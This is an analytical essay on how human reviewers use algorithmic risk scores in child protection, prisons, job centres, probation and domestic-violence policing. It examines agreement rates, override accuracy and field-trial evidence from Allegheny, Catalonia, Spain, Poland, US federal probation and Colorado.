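A worker who explains away a score may be using knowledge that the tool lacks, or may be defending a decision already made. The reasons workers give in these studies vary in quality. If a score rests on the history of a parent who never sees the child, there is good reason to lower it. A worker who cites an open case is objecting to the indicated action rather than to the score. Saying that a family's troubles are in the past is weaker still, because the tool predicts from the past, and a worker needs some reason to think that this family's past is a worse guide than other families'. Kawakami and colleagues saw a screener who had such a reason, because a parent with a criminal history had kept a clean record for a decade and showed other signs of having started a new life.

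The overall pattern in Douglas County is harder to defend than many of the individual reasons, because teams looked for faults only in scores that differed from their own judgment. This habit can leave a team at least as confident as it began, whatever the score, although a busy team might reasonably save its scrutiny for surprises. Suppose a team puts the odds that a child will be removed at 1 to 9, and that a high score should triple those odds and a low score should cut them to a third. If the team accepts a low score, its odds fall to 1 to 27. If it explains away a high score, its odds stay at 1 to 9 when they should have risen to 1 to 3. In practice, high and low scores alike should change the odds less than this, because the team has already read much of the same history.

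Better evidence could separate the two explanations. If a caseworker blames a father's records for a high score, for example, an agency can easily check by rerunning the score without them. It could also give different teams the same closed report, showing some a score of 4 and others 17. If only the teams shown 17 mention the family's counsellor, they are probably using the counsellor to defend their decision. Before opening the score, teams working on live reports could write down what they know that isn't in the tool's data and whether it makes removal more or less likely.

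The topics that teams discuss are a less certain guide to how they use the score. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection by Grimon and Mills, access to the score shifted discussion towards subjects that the tool's data didn't cover. The teams may have been making good use of their own knowledge, or they may have been looking for reasons to dismiss the score. Grimon and Mills also found that harm to children fell, which favours the first explanation, at least for the teams they studied.

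The agency could also test whether teams have good reasons for explaining away scores of 19 by checking whether those children come to less harm than other children who score 19. Removals alone aren't enough to measure harm, because closing a report also makes removal less likely. The agency would need a measure that depends less on its own decisions, such as hospital treatment for injuries.

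## What does a high rate of agreement show?

Critics of risk scores often call human review a rubber stamp, and they usually point to how seldom reviewers change anything. They often cite similar figures from three European systems, though each figure measures something different. Staff in Catalan prisons change the computed risk level in about 3 per cent of assessments. Clerks in Polish job centres changed an unemployed person's profile in under 1 per cent of cases. About 95 per cent of the time, Spanish police keep the risk level that their domestic violence system calculates.

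### Catalan prisons

RisCanvi (Catalan for "risk change") is the risk assessment system that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009. Staff are supposed to reassess each prisoner every six months. In the full version, they record whether each of 43 risk factors is present, and the software returns a low, medium or high level for each of five outcomes: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of the sentence, reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. A shorter, ten-factor version serves as a first screen. The levels inform treatment plans and recommendations on leave and parole.

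The 3 per cent figure comes from the newspaper La Vanguardia. As quoted in the Spanish magazine Telos, it reported that prison staff had contradicted the tool in only 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,900 times. A Catalan official gave a compatible figure in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, saying that the tool's result matches the validators' in 95 per cent of cases, "if not more". Validators are the hundred or so staff who check and close the assessments. Since one full assessment now produces five risk levels, the rate of disagreement on individual levels could be even lower. If staff changed only one level each time they disagreed, they left more than 99 per cent of levels unchanged.

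Who changes a level, and how, varies between prisons. *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023) draws on 20 interviews from 2022 with prison staff, officials, judges, prosecutors and lawyers. The official manual lets the team correct a level but doesn't explain when or how. Officials said the team should agree on the change, give reasons and alter the level directly. One validator said she often changed levels, in both directions, and did so alone. A validator at another prison said her team rarely changed levels and that she had only ever raised them.

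The first validator also said that when she disagrees with a level, she first rechecks the risk factors to see whether a change there would produce a different result. She overrides the level only if that fails, so the 3 per cent figure would not include disagreements she resolves by changing the risk factors.

A small change to the factors can change the risk level. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, describes how the shorter version scores the risk of violence in prison. A convicted prisoner starts at −3. A history of violence, bad behaviour in prison, and drug or alcohol problems each add 3 points, and a lack of money adds 2. In the audit's example, a convicted prisoner with a violent history and no money scores 2, which is below the cutoff of 5, so the level is low. If a validator decides that this prisoner also has a drug problem, the score rises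 to 5 and the level becomes high. In a count of overrides, this case appears as agreement, as do those in which Allegheny County workers influenced a score through what they entered. Two of the professionals told Alemán Aróstegui that staff sometimes word their evidence to influence how a factor is later rated.

Other disagreements don't change the recorded level. All the professionals she interviewed said that the result sometimes differed from the team's own view. Some didn't change it because they thought it mattered little. Others thought they had no grounds to change it if they had filled in the form correctly. A lawyer on one team said that when old, unchangeable facts had produced a high level, they explained this in their report but didn't change the level. Teams can also recommend leave for a prisoner with a high level if they have a plan to manage the risk. A prison could therefore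 change no levels and still send many high-risk prisoners out on leave.

The interviews also contain evidence of deference. A psychologist said that staff couldn't challenge a level they disagreed with because they didn't know how the algorithm weighted the factors. Several people said they lacked the time to do assessments properly, and an official who decides on leave thought staff corrected levels less often than they should. This testimony supports the critics better than the 3 per cent figure does. In *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, Desmarais quotes the head of Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, as saying there is "no inside data" on how staff handle the tool's suggestions.

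Leaving a risk level unchanged can harm a prisoner even if the team has privately dismissed it. Judges usually receive the levels without an explanation. Of the three judges Alemán Aróstegui interviewed, only one knew that staff could correct a level, and one said a favourable report made no sense to him if the team had left a high level unchanged.

Catalonia still uses RisCanvi. Dribia Data Research found that nobody had updated the newest models' weights and cutoffs since 2017, and recommended a new model or, failing that, a review of the cutoffs. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025), the justice department planned to introduce a recalibrated version that year. A change rate that goes back to 2009 combines several versions of the tool, so it would be a poor guide to the rate for a recalibrated version.

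### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. Software calculated each person's profile from their registration details and their answers in an interview with a clerk, who could then change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in 0.58 per cent of cases.

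This is the lowest change rate of the three, and it's hard to believe that the software was right in every other case. The clerks also entered the answers, so a clerk who thought someone needed training could record a doubtful answer in the way most likely to lead to training, and would then have no reason to change the profile. The 0.58 per cent counts only the disagreements that remained after the interview.

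Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had used a regulation to specify which data it collected, and the constitution required a statute. The ruling did not depend on how often clerks agreed with the software. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

### Police protection in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form when the woman makes her complaint, and the software calculates a risk level, which determines the protection she gets. Officers fill in a second form later to update the level.

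Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, takes the 95 per cent figure from a 2022 Eticas audit, which found that officers had changed about 5 per cent of the risk levels. Officers could raise a level but not lower it, and had to write an extra report to justify doing so. Martínez Cristóbal sees the low rate of changes as submission to the machine and attributes it largely to overwork and the extra writing.

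Both explanations are plausible, but the ban on lowering a level would hide disagreement even among officers with plenty of time. Suppose officers think that 5 per cent of levels are too low and another 5 per cent are too high. They raise the first group but cannot lower the second. The record shows 95 per cent agreement, although the officers agree with only 90 per cent of the levels.

The figure is also getting old. Desmarais describes a version of VioGén with 35 risk factors, but the current form has about 43, and officers may respond to it differently. The interior ministry also issued new instructions on protective measures in 2025.

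### Two offices with the same rate

Even a perfect record of every disagreement would not show whether the reviewers were right. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no scores, 100 of which are wrong. If reviewers in each office disagree with the tool 50 times, both offices report 95 per cent agreement.

In the first office, case managers disagree with 45 wrong scores and 5 right ones. Because a score can only be yes or no, reversing a wrong one makes it right. The reversals therefore raise the number of correct results by 40, from 900 to 940.

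In the second office, the disagreements are random. One score in ten is wrong, so about one disagreement in ten is with a wrong score. The office corrects 5 results and makes 45 correct ones wrong. That leaves 860 correct results, compared with 900 if it had accepted every score.

Write *c* for the number of wrong scores an office corrects. The other 50 − *c* disagreements spoil right scores, so

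correct results = 900 + *c* − (50 − *c*) = 850 + 2*c*

The number of correct results can range from 850 to 950, depending on *c*. To improve on the scores alone, an office must correct more than 25 wrong scores, which means that more than half of its disagreements must be right. This is hard when only a tenth of the scores are wrong. An agency therefore can't improve its results just by urging staff to disagree more often. If the second office doubled its random disagreements to 100, it would have 820 correct results.

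This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. In domestic violence cases, leaving a woman unprotected is usually far worse than sending a patrol she didn't need. Suppose the second office, like the Spanish police, could only change a no to a yes, and one missed danger is as bad as nine false alarms. Its 5 corrections would then balance the 45 false alarms it added. If a missed danger were even worse than that, even random changes would be worth making, though the office could get the same benefit by lowering the tool's cutoff.

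### Measures that tell the offices apart

The offices differ in the share of wrong scores that reviewers change and the share of right scores that they make wrong. A good reviewer changes a large share of the wrong scores and few of the right ones.

| Measure | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong scores changed | 45 of 100 (45%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Right scores spoiled | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
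| Disagreements that were right | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Correct results after review | 940 | 860 |

Reviewers in the second office are as likely to change a right score as a wrong one, so their disagreements don't help identify which scores are wrong. Reviewers in the first office are about 80 times as likely to change a wrong score as a right one. But they still leave 55 wrong scores in place, and no one could tell this from the office's agreement rate or its good final result.

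Neither share shows what the reviewers would have decided without the tool. Finding that out requires a judgement recorded before they see the score. The second office's reviewers might have ignored every score and formed their own opinions, which differed from the tool's in 50 cases. They would then have reached the same 860 correct results without its scores, and the office's 95 per cent agreement rate would not reflect any influence from the tool.

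Suppose the first office's reviewers initially disagreed with 150 scores, of which 60 were wrong and 90 were right. Working alone, they would have had 900 + 60 − 90 = 870 correct results. After seeing the scores, they changed their judgment to match the score in 100 of the 150 cases. The score was right in 85 of these and wrong in 15, so they ended with 870 + 85 − 15 = 940 correct results.

The reviewers accepted the score in 85 of the 90 cases where it could correct them (94 per cent), and in 15 of the 60 where it could mislead them (25 per cent). The second percentage directly measures harmful deference, which a final agreement rate can't do.

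Researchers don't always mean the same thing when they report that people "followed" a tool. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges followed one risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and that participants in a laboratory study changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The 70 per cent includes cases in which a judge would have made the same decision anyway, while the 7 per cent counts only changed predictions, so the two figures can't show whether the judges or the participants deferred more. Such changes are easier to measure in an experiment than from an agency's records. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) used an experiment to study a version of RisCanvi in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*.

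### Agreement by chance

If a tool and a reviewer each flag few people, they will agree on most cases even if they never flag the same person. Suppose the tool flags 25 people out of 1,000, and the reviewer, who hasn't seen the scores, flags 25 others. They disagree about those 50 people and agree about the remaining 950, so their agreement rate is 95 per cent.

A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

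κ = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the observed agreement rate and *q* is the rate expected by chance, given how often the tool and the reviewer each give a yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this case *q* = 0.025² + 0.975² ≈ 0.951, so kappa is about −0.03. If the tool and the reviewer each gave a yes to 500 people and still disagreed 50 times, *q* would be 0.5 and kappa 0.9.

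This calculation isn't possible for the two offices because their numbers leave out how many scores were yes. Kappa wouldn't distinguish the offices anyway, because it measures how well the reviewer and the tool agree, not which of them was right. It is most useful when reviewers make their judgements before seeing the score. A reviewer who sees the scores first and copies every one gets a perfect kappa of 1.

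Correcting for agreement that would occur without the tool's help could lower RisCanvi's agreement rate by a large amount. Dribia Data Research found that most assessments gave a low risk level for every outcome, so a validator who expected nearly everyone to be low-risk would agree with the tool most of the time anyway.

### When near-total agreement is a warning

Defenders of the rubber-stamp argument can reasonably reply that no tool that predicts human behaviour is right 99 per cent of the time, so reviewers who change almost nothing in tens of thousands of cases must be letting errors through.

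The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Reviewers can't correct more scores than they change, so

share of wrong scores changed ≤ change rate / error rate

If 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong, an office that changes 50 scores can correct at most half of the errors. If it changes 6, it can correct at most 6 per cent, however good its judgement. If one Polish profile in twenty was wrong, clerks who changed 0.58 per cent of profiles corrected at most 12 per cent of the errors at that stage, whatever their reasons for changing so few.

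The difficulty is deciding what the error rate is. In the RisCanvi audit, the full version failed to give a high level in 44 per cent of the cases where violence in prison followed within six months, and gave a high level in 21 per cent of the cases where none followed. About 13 per cent of all assessments preceded such violence. If that proportion also holds for the full version, about 240 levels in every 1,000 assessments didn't match what happened. Changing 3.2 per cent of the levels, or 32 in every 1,000, would leave at least 200 mismatches.

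But most of those mismatches may not be errors a reviewer could have caught. A high level, like a score of 20 in Douglas County, can be sound even if the predicted event never happens. The audit also counted a medium level as a failure if violence followed. A validator can be blamed for missing an error only if something in the file, or in what the staff knew, pointed to it.

Even learning the outcome can take years. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) examined whether 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons were followed by reoffending within five years. They needed a set of legal rules to decide this, because a former prisoner may go back to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence. In other settings, the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem known as selective labels.

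Near-total agreement is a serious warning when reviewers changed far fewer scores than they could have recognised as wrong, and had no other way to correct the errors. The warning is weaker if staff can alter the inputs, as in Catalonia, or if the rules stop them from recording half of their objections, as in Spain. It may be no warning at all if the cases are easy, since reviewers should almost always agree with a tool that, for example, checks whether applicants are over 65.

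With 89,638 assessments, chance variation in a rate of 3.2 per cent is only about a tenth of a percentage point either way, so chance doesn't explain the low rate. The number of cases therefore matters less than critics suggest. More cases would make the figure more precise but wouldn't help identify which risk levels the staff should have changed.

An agency can better interpret a high rate of agreement by asking some reviewers to judge real cases before they see the score. Catalan teams, for instance, could write down their own five levels for a few hundred prisoners before the software produced its results. If 97 per cent of their levels matched the software's, a change rate of 3 per cent would need no further explanation. If only 75 per cent matched and the teams still changed just 3 per cent, they would be giving way in most of their disagreements, and the prison service would need to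 find out whether they were right to.

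## Do reviewers catch the scores that are wrong?

Researchers usually can't tell which of a tool's scores were wrong. In Allegheny County they can, because a software fault gave the tool false information about many families from its launch in August 2016. Screeners worked with the resulting scores for more than two years without knowing about the fault.

### A fault that served as a test

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a fault in a county's risk-scoring tool to test whether screeners go along with a score when it is wrong. While a screener handled a report, the tool searched the county's databases for information, and some of these searches wrongly returned a zero. A father named in three earlier reports, for example, might appear to have none. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct records, so for each report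 they knew both the score the screener saw and the one the screener should have seen.

Suppose three reports all showed a score of 13, but their correct scores were 8, 13 and 18. Screeners who followed the tool would treat the three alike. If screeners investigated reports like the third more often, they must have learned about the danger from something else, such as the phone call or the family's records.

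The test covers 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. It leaves out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice about those.

| Score on the screen | Correct score | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11–15 | As shown, or lower | About 30% |
| 18 or more for placement (screen in by default) | Any | 66% |
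| 18 or more for placement (screen in by default) | Below 18 for placement | 57% |

Screeners were about twice as likely to investigate a report with a middling score if the score should have been higher. They were also less likely to follow the default to investigate when it appeared by mistake, even though closing such a report needed a supervisor's approval. Some reports should have shown the default but didn't, and their placement scores were more than 12 points too low. Screeners investigated these about as often as reports that correctly showed the default.

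Later decisions suggest that the screeners had good grounds. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15 per cent of the others. The investigators didn't see the scores, so they weren't just following the tool.

The "correct" score here is the one the model would have produced with the right data, and even that score could be wrong about a family. The test shows how screeners coped with bad data, which is only one reason a score can be wrong.

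### How much the test proves

In a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data with a model that allowed for allegation type, month and individual screener. They found that the score on the screen was too low for 53 per cent of 10,946 reports, correct for 22 per cent and too high for 24 per cent. Many of the errors were mild, and an error such as a 12 instead of a 13 was not worth catching. Only 10 per cent of cases were more than five points out.

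The evidence is much stronger for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. The fault removed the default from 1,958 reports that should have had it, and screeners investigated those about as often as the 891 reports that correctly showed it. Only 41 reports showed the default by mistake. With so few cases, a rate of 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could easily equal the overall 66 per cent.

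The second paper also found tentative evidence that mistaken defaults influenced decisions. Reports with a mistaken default had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated as similar reports with no default, although this result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Once investigated, these families were also less likely than similar ones to receive services. The first paper's claim that screeners resisted wrong scores even when a supervisor had to approve is therefore weakly supported.

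The fault also wasn't random. It could turn a long history into a zero, but it couldn't change the record of a family with no history. Fogliato and colleagues found that families whose scores were too low were more likely to need services than other families with the same correct score. Some of the screeners' apparent skill at catching these errors may therefore reflect more alarming phone calls about these families.

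A screener could also avoid an error without noticing it. Someone who ignored the score and read the file would make the same decision whether the score was right or wrong, and would seem to be good at catching errors. Screeners didn't ignore the tool altogether. After its launch, the screen-in rate rose from 65 to 77 per cent for reports whose correct placement score was 18 or more, and fell from 61 to 49 per cent for the rest. But Fogliato and colleagues found that, apart from that jump at 18, decisions were on average no more closely related to the correct score than before the launch. For most reports, screeners may have avoided the tool's errors because they were in the habit of making up their own minds.

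### Experience and race

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that screeners might have coped well because many had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the county's records. If so, an agency would lose this protection as experienced staff left. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested the idea by comparing 11 senior screeners with 16 juniors who started after the tool's launch and 49 temporary staff. Each senior screener had handled at least 300 reports before the launch and at least 300 after it.

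Experience made no clear difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. Among reports with no default, a score that was too low raised the chance of investigation by about 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for juniors and 14 for temporary staff, compared with reports that correctly showed the same score. None of the three groups reacted measurably to scores that were too high.

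Experience affected decisions in other ways. When reports had the same score and similar allegations, senior screeners were more likely than juniors to investigate, by about ten percentage points at a score of 1 and four at a score of 20. Each extra point on the score raised a senior screener's chance of investigating by 0.8 percentage points and a junior's by 1.1. The study had no good measure of which children were being maltreated, so it can't show whose decisions were better. But it gives an agency little reason to assume that its senior screeners will catch the tool's mistakes.

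The fault also distorted comparisons by race. Among reports with the same displayed score, screeners investigated those about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. The gap almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for the direction of the error, because scores that were too high were more common for white children. Most of the difference therefore came from the software, but an auditor who had only the displayed scores would have attributed it to bias among the screeners.

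After the county fixed the fault in February 2019, the gap at the same score was 5.5 points. It shrank to less than one point when the researchers adjusted for the allegations and other features of each report. This doesn't rule out bias, because if people report Black families more readily or make different allegations about them, adjusting for the contents of a report hides that unfairness.

### When officers override a correctly calculated score

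In most overrides, the tool has the right data and calculates the score correctly, but the case manager thinks the result is wrong for this person. Studies of probation and prisons test these overrides by checking whether the original or the changed risk level better predicted who reoffended. Their results are much less favourable to reviewers.

The largest study is of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers use to estimate the chance that someone on supervision will reoffend. The officer scores 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person at one of four risk levels, from low to high. Officers can change the level if a supervisor approves.

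Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6 per cent of them, raising it in about 99 per cent of those cases. Some overrides followed a policy that let officers raise the level for certain groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. Others were at the officer's discretion and needed a written justification.

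The researchers measured accuracy with a statistic called the AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again within two years had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, with a tie counting as half. A perfect tool scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of changed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
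| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex offence policy lowered the AUC the most. Officers moved 93 per cent of this group to the high level, and if everyone has the same level, every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. This loss reflects the policy more than officers' ability to judge individuals. Discretionary overrides are a fairer test of that ability, and the loss from them was smaller but still clear. These figures cover only people with overrides. Across everyone on supervision, the loss would be much smaller, since officers left nine levels in ten unchanged.

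Defenders of the officers can argue that a correct override may look like a mistake, because an officer who recognises that someone is dangerous and supervises them more closely may prevent them from reoffending. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because 15 per cent of the people with overrides were arrested again, whether they are grouped by their old risk levels or their new ones. But both groupings contain the same people and the same arrests, so the two overall rates would match even if closer supervision had prevented hundreds of crimes.

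A better reply comes from an earlier study by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, summarised in the 2020 paper. It covered 58,524 assessments and found that people whose risk level had been overridden had about the same rate of new arrests as others at their original level. If the officers had picked out people who were more dangerous than their scores suggested, closer supervision would have had to offset the extra danger almost exactly. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that most of these people were about as risky as the tool had estimated.

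The officers' reasons support this reading. More than half of the reasons they gave for discretionary overrides were factors the PCRA already measures, such as drug problems, criminal history and failure to comply with supervision. In practice, officers counted these factors twice, though they may have thought the tool gave them too little weight.

However, officers made some overrides for reasons other than predicted risk. In about 9 per cent of the discretionary overrides with a recorded reason, the officer cited electronic or other location monitoring, which takes up staff time whatever the person's risk. Counting these overrides as failed predictions makes the officers seem less accurate than they were.

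### The same pattern in Canada

Canadian studies of a family of tools called the Level of Service inventories had similar findings. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied one of these tools, the LS/CMI. Officers overrode the risk level for 35.1 per cent of 1,905 people convicted of sex offences and 15.1 per cent of 24,245 others, mostly to raise it. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the changed levels predicted every type of reoffending the study measured less well than the original levels did.

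*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) is a larger and more recent study, covering 40,539 people in Ontario. It found overrides in 15.4 per cent of cases, and 94.1 per cent of those overrides raised the risk level. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals. The use of overrides also varied with gender, race and type of offence, so these errors may affect some groups more than others.

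Orton's earlier thesis on the same data, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), found a possible exception. Among people convicted of violent or sexual offences, the changed levels were slightly better at predicting new sexual offences, though the difference could be due to chance. Officers who raise the level of someone convicted of a sex offence are presumably worried about another one, so a test that counts every kind of arrest may miss what they got right. Even so, the same overrides made the levels worse at predicting violence.

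Override rates differ widely between services. Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, found overrides for 32.5 per cent of 597 young people in Quebec, nearly all upward. McCafferty's 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, also summarised by Cohen and colleagues, found them in 7 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell slightly in Ohio, but the drop could have been due to chance. The difference in rates probably reflects local habits and rules as well as how often the tools were wrong. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) notes that overrides are less well understood because research has concentrated on making risk classification more accurate.

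### What experiments add

Portela and colleagues tested whether seeing a prediction from a statistical version of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, improves people's own predictions. They recruited 541 members of the public through an online platform and 68 people with relevant training, of whom 43 had a background in criminology or prison work and 25 were data scientists or data science students.

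Each participant read 11 cases and estimated the chance of a violent offence after release. The researchers had built the cases by mixing features of real prisoners' records, and they included some that the tool got wrong. Most participants then saw the tool's prediction and could revise their estimates, while a control group never saw it.

Seeing the tool's prediction generally made people more accurate. The average AUC of the trained participants rose from 0.64 to 0.71. On the final set of cases, however, the tool alone scored 0.75, so people who used it did no better than the tool itself. The samples were small, and few of the differences between participants who saw the prediction and the control group were statistically significant.

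Participants with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37 per cent of their initial predictions, compared with about 26 per cent for the public and 13 per cent for the data scientists. These rates don't measure harmful deference, because they include both good and bad revisions.

Participants' first estimates also moved closer to the tool's as they worked through the cases. They were learning to predict the tool, much as the screening teams in Douglas County tried to guess the score. This is a problem for any agency that records a worker's judgement before showing the score, because after hundreds of cases that judgement may be much less independent of the tool.

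Two Dutch studies tested government staff more directly. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared how far people followed the same advice when it came from an algorithm and when it came from a human expert. It found no greater tendency to follow the algorithm in three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants. These results don't rule out too much trust in the algorithm, since people could trust both sources too much to the same degree.

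Participants in the second experiment also showed selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly pursued families for childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade.

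In *"Just like I thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Officers like these would reject a wrong recommendation if their own instinct was right, but they would also reject a correct one if their instinct was wrong, which is when a tool could help most.

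Fogliato and colleagues looked for selective adherence in real decisions in Allegheny County. They found that screeners' responses to the score did not differ significantly by the child's race or the neighbourhood's poverty. Their method could detect only those two kinds of selective adherence, so it couldn't show whether screeners, like the Douglas County teams, accepted scores that confirmed their view of a particular family.

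### Why the answers differ

Reviewers can improve on a score only if they have information that the tool didn't use. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example is a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) takes its title from this example. The screeners in Allegheny County had plenty of extra information, because they had spoken to the caller and could open records that the tool had failed to read. The participants in Portela and colleagues' experiment had no extra information, since they saw only the 23 facts that the tool used. The federal probation officers could have had some, but most of the reasons they gave repeated what was already on the form.

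Reviewers are also more likely to catch an error if the records reveal it. When the Allegheny tool wrongly counted a father's earlier reports as zero, the real reports were still in the county's database, and a screener who read them would worry about the family whatever the score. An error that raises the score is harder to see. A wrong zero can raise it if the missing fact would have lowered it, and few screeners are likely to check whether a reassuring fact is missing. If the model gives a factor the wrong weight, the file contains no sign of the error, so even a probation officer who read the records perfectly wouldn't learn from them that the PCRA gives drug use too little weight.

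De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners would have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" beside a thick file would surely have questioned it. But the researchers worried that screeners might trust the summary and stop opening the file.

Fear of blame makes reviewers more alert to some errors than to others. If a case manager lowers someone's risk level and that person then hurts somebody, the decision is easy to find and criticise, but hardly anyone notices when raising a level gives someone more supervision than they need. Cohen and colleagues report that many federal officers wanted to "err on the side of caution" with people convicted of sex offences, which could explain why nearly all the overrides raised the risk level.

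Caution alone can't explain what happened in Allegheny County, however, because screeners distinguished scores that were too low from scores that were right. If they had only been cautious, they would have investigated more reports at every score. They were therefore using real information, though caution may explain why they used it less when a score was too high.

Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used arithmetic mistakes people had made when calculating recommended sentences. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but followed ones that were too low for violent offences. An agency whose reviewers catch errors in one direction can't assume they will also catch errors in the other.

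Removing the fear of blame would not necessarily make overrides accurate either. In Guay and Parent's study of 3,646 people in Canada, officers overrode only 237 risk levels and lowered 144 of them, so they were willing to take a risk on people. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the changed levels still predicted reoffending less well than the original levels.

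## Does giving reviewers a score lead to better outcomes?

Reviewers who catch some of a tool's mistakes may still do no better for the people they serve than reviewers without one. To find out whether a score helps, researchers have to compare outcomes in similar cases with and without it. The best evidence of this kind comes from child protection and includes a randomised trial that measured harm using hospital records, which the agency doesn't control.

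### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran the trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, and describe it in *Better Together?* Their sample is 4,681 children named on 2,832 reports. The team meetings and the tool were much like Douglas County's, and each team had about five workers. When a household first came up during the trial, it was randomly assigned to one of two groups. Teams could see the scores for one group but not the other. The household stayed in its group if it was reported again.

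The tool's screen showed no score for households in the control group, while teams could choose whether to look at the score for the others. Teams recorded the score in their notes in 73 per cent of those cases, and may have looked at it in more without writing it down. Teams usually opened the score after hearing the allegation and before discussing what to do.

Grimon and Mills then counted six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial.

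| Type of visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six fell, but none of the falls was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. The researchers also averaged the six measures into a "harm index", which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

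A p-value of 0.046 is modest support, especially because the researchers had many results to choose from. Their plan named the hospital measures but not a way to combine them. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, also lists the length of teams' notes, the time per decision and the investigation rate as primary outcomes. But other ways of combining the hospital measures give similar results, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.10.

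The random assignment was also flawed. A software error overwrote the original group assignments of 238 children, and the researchers excluded them. An attempt to fix the error moved another 80 children from the control group to the group with scores. If none of those 80 had made any relevant hospital visits, the estimated fall in the index would shrink to 0.04 and its p-value would rise to 0.10.

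The most striking result is that, of the 1 per cent of children with the most harm, about 31 were in the control group and 16 were in the slightly larger group whose reviewers had scores. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it included fewer than 50 children.

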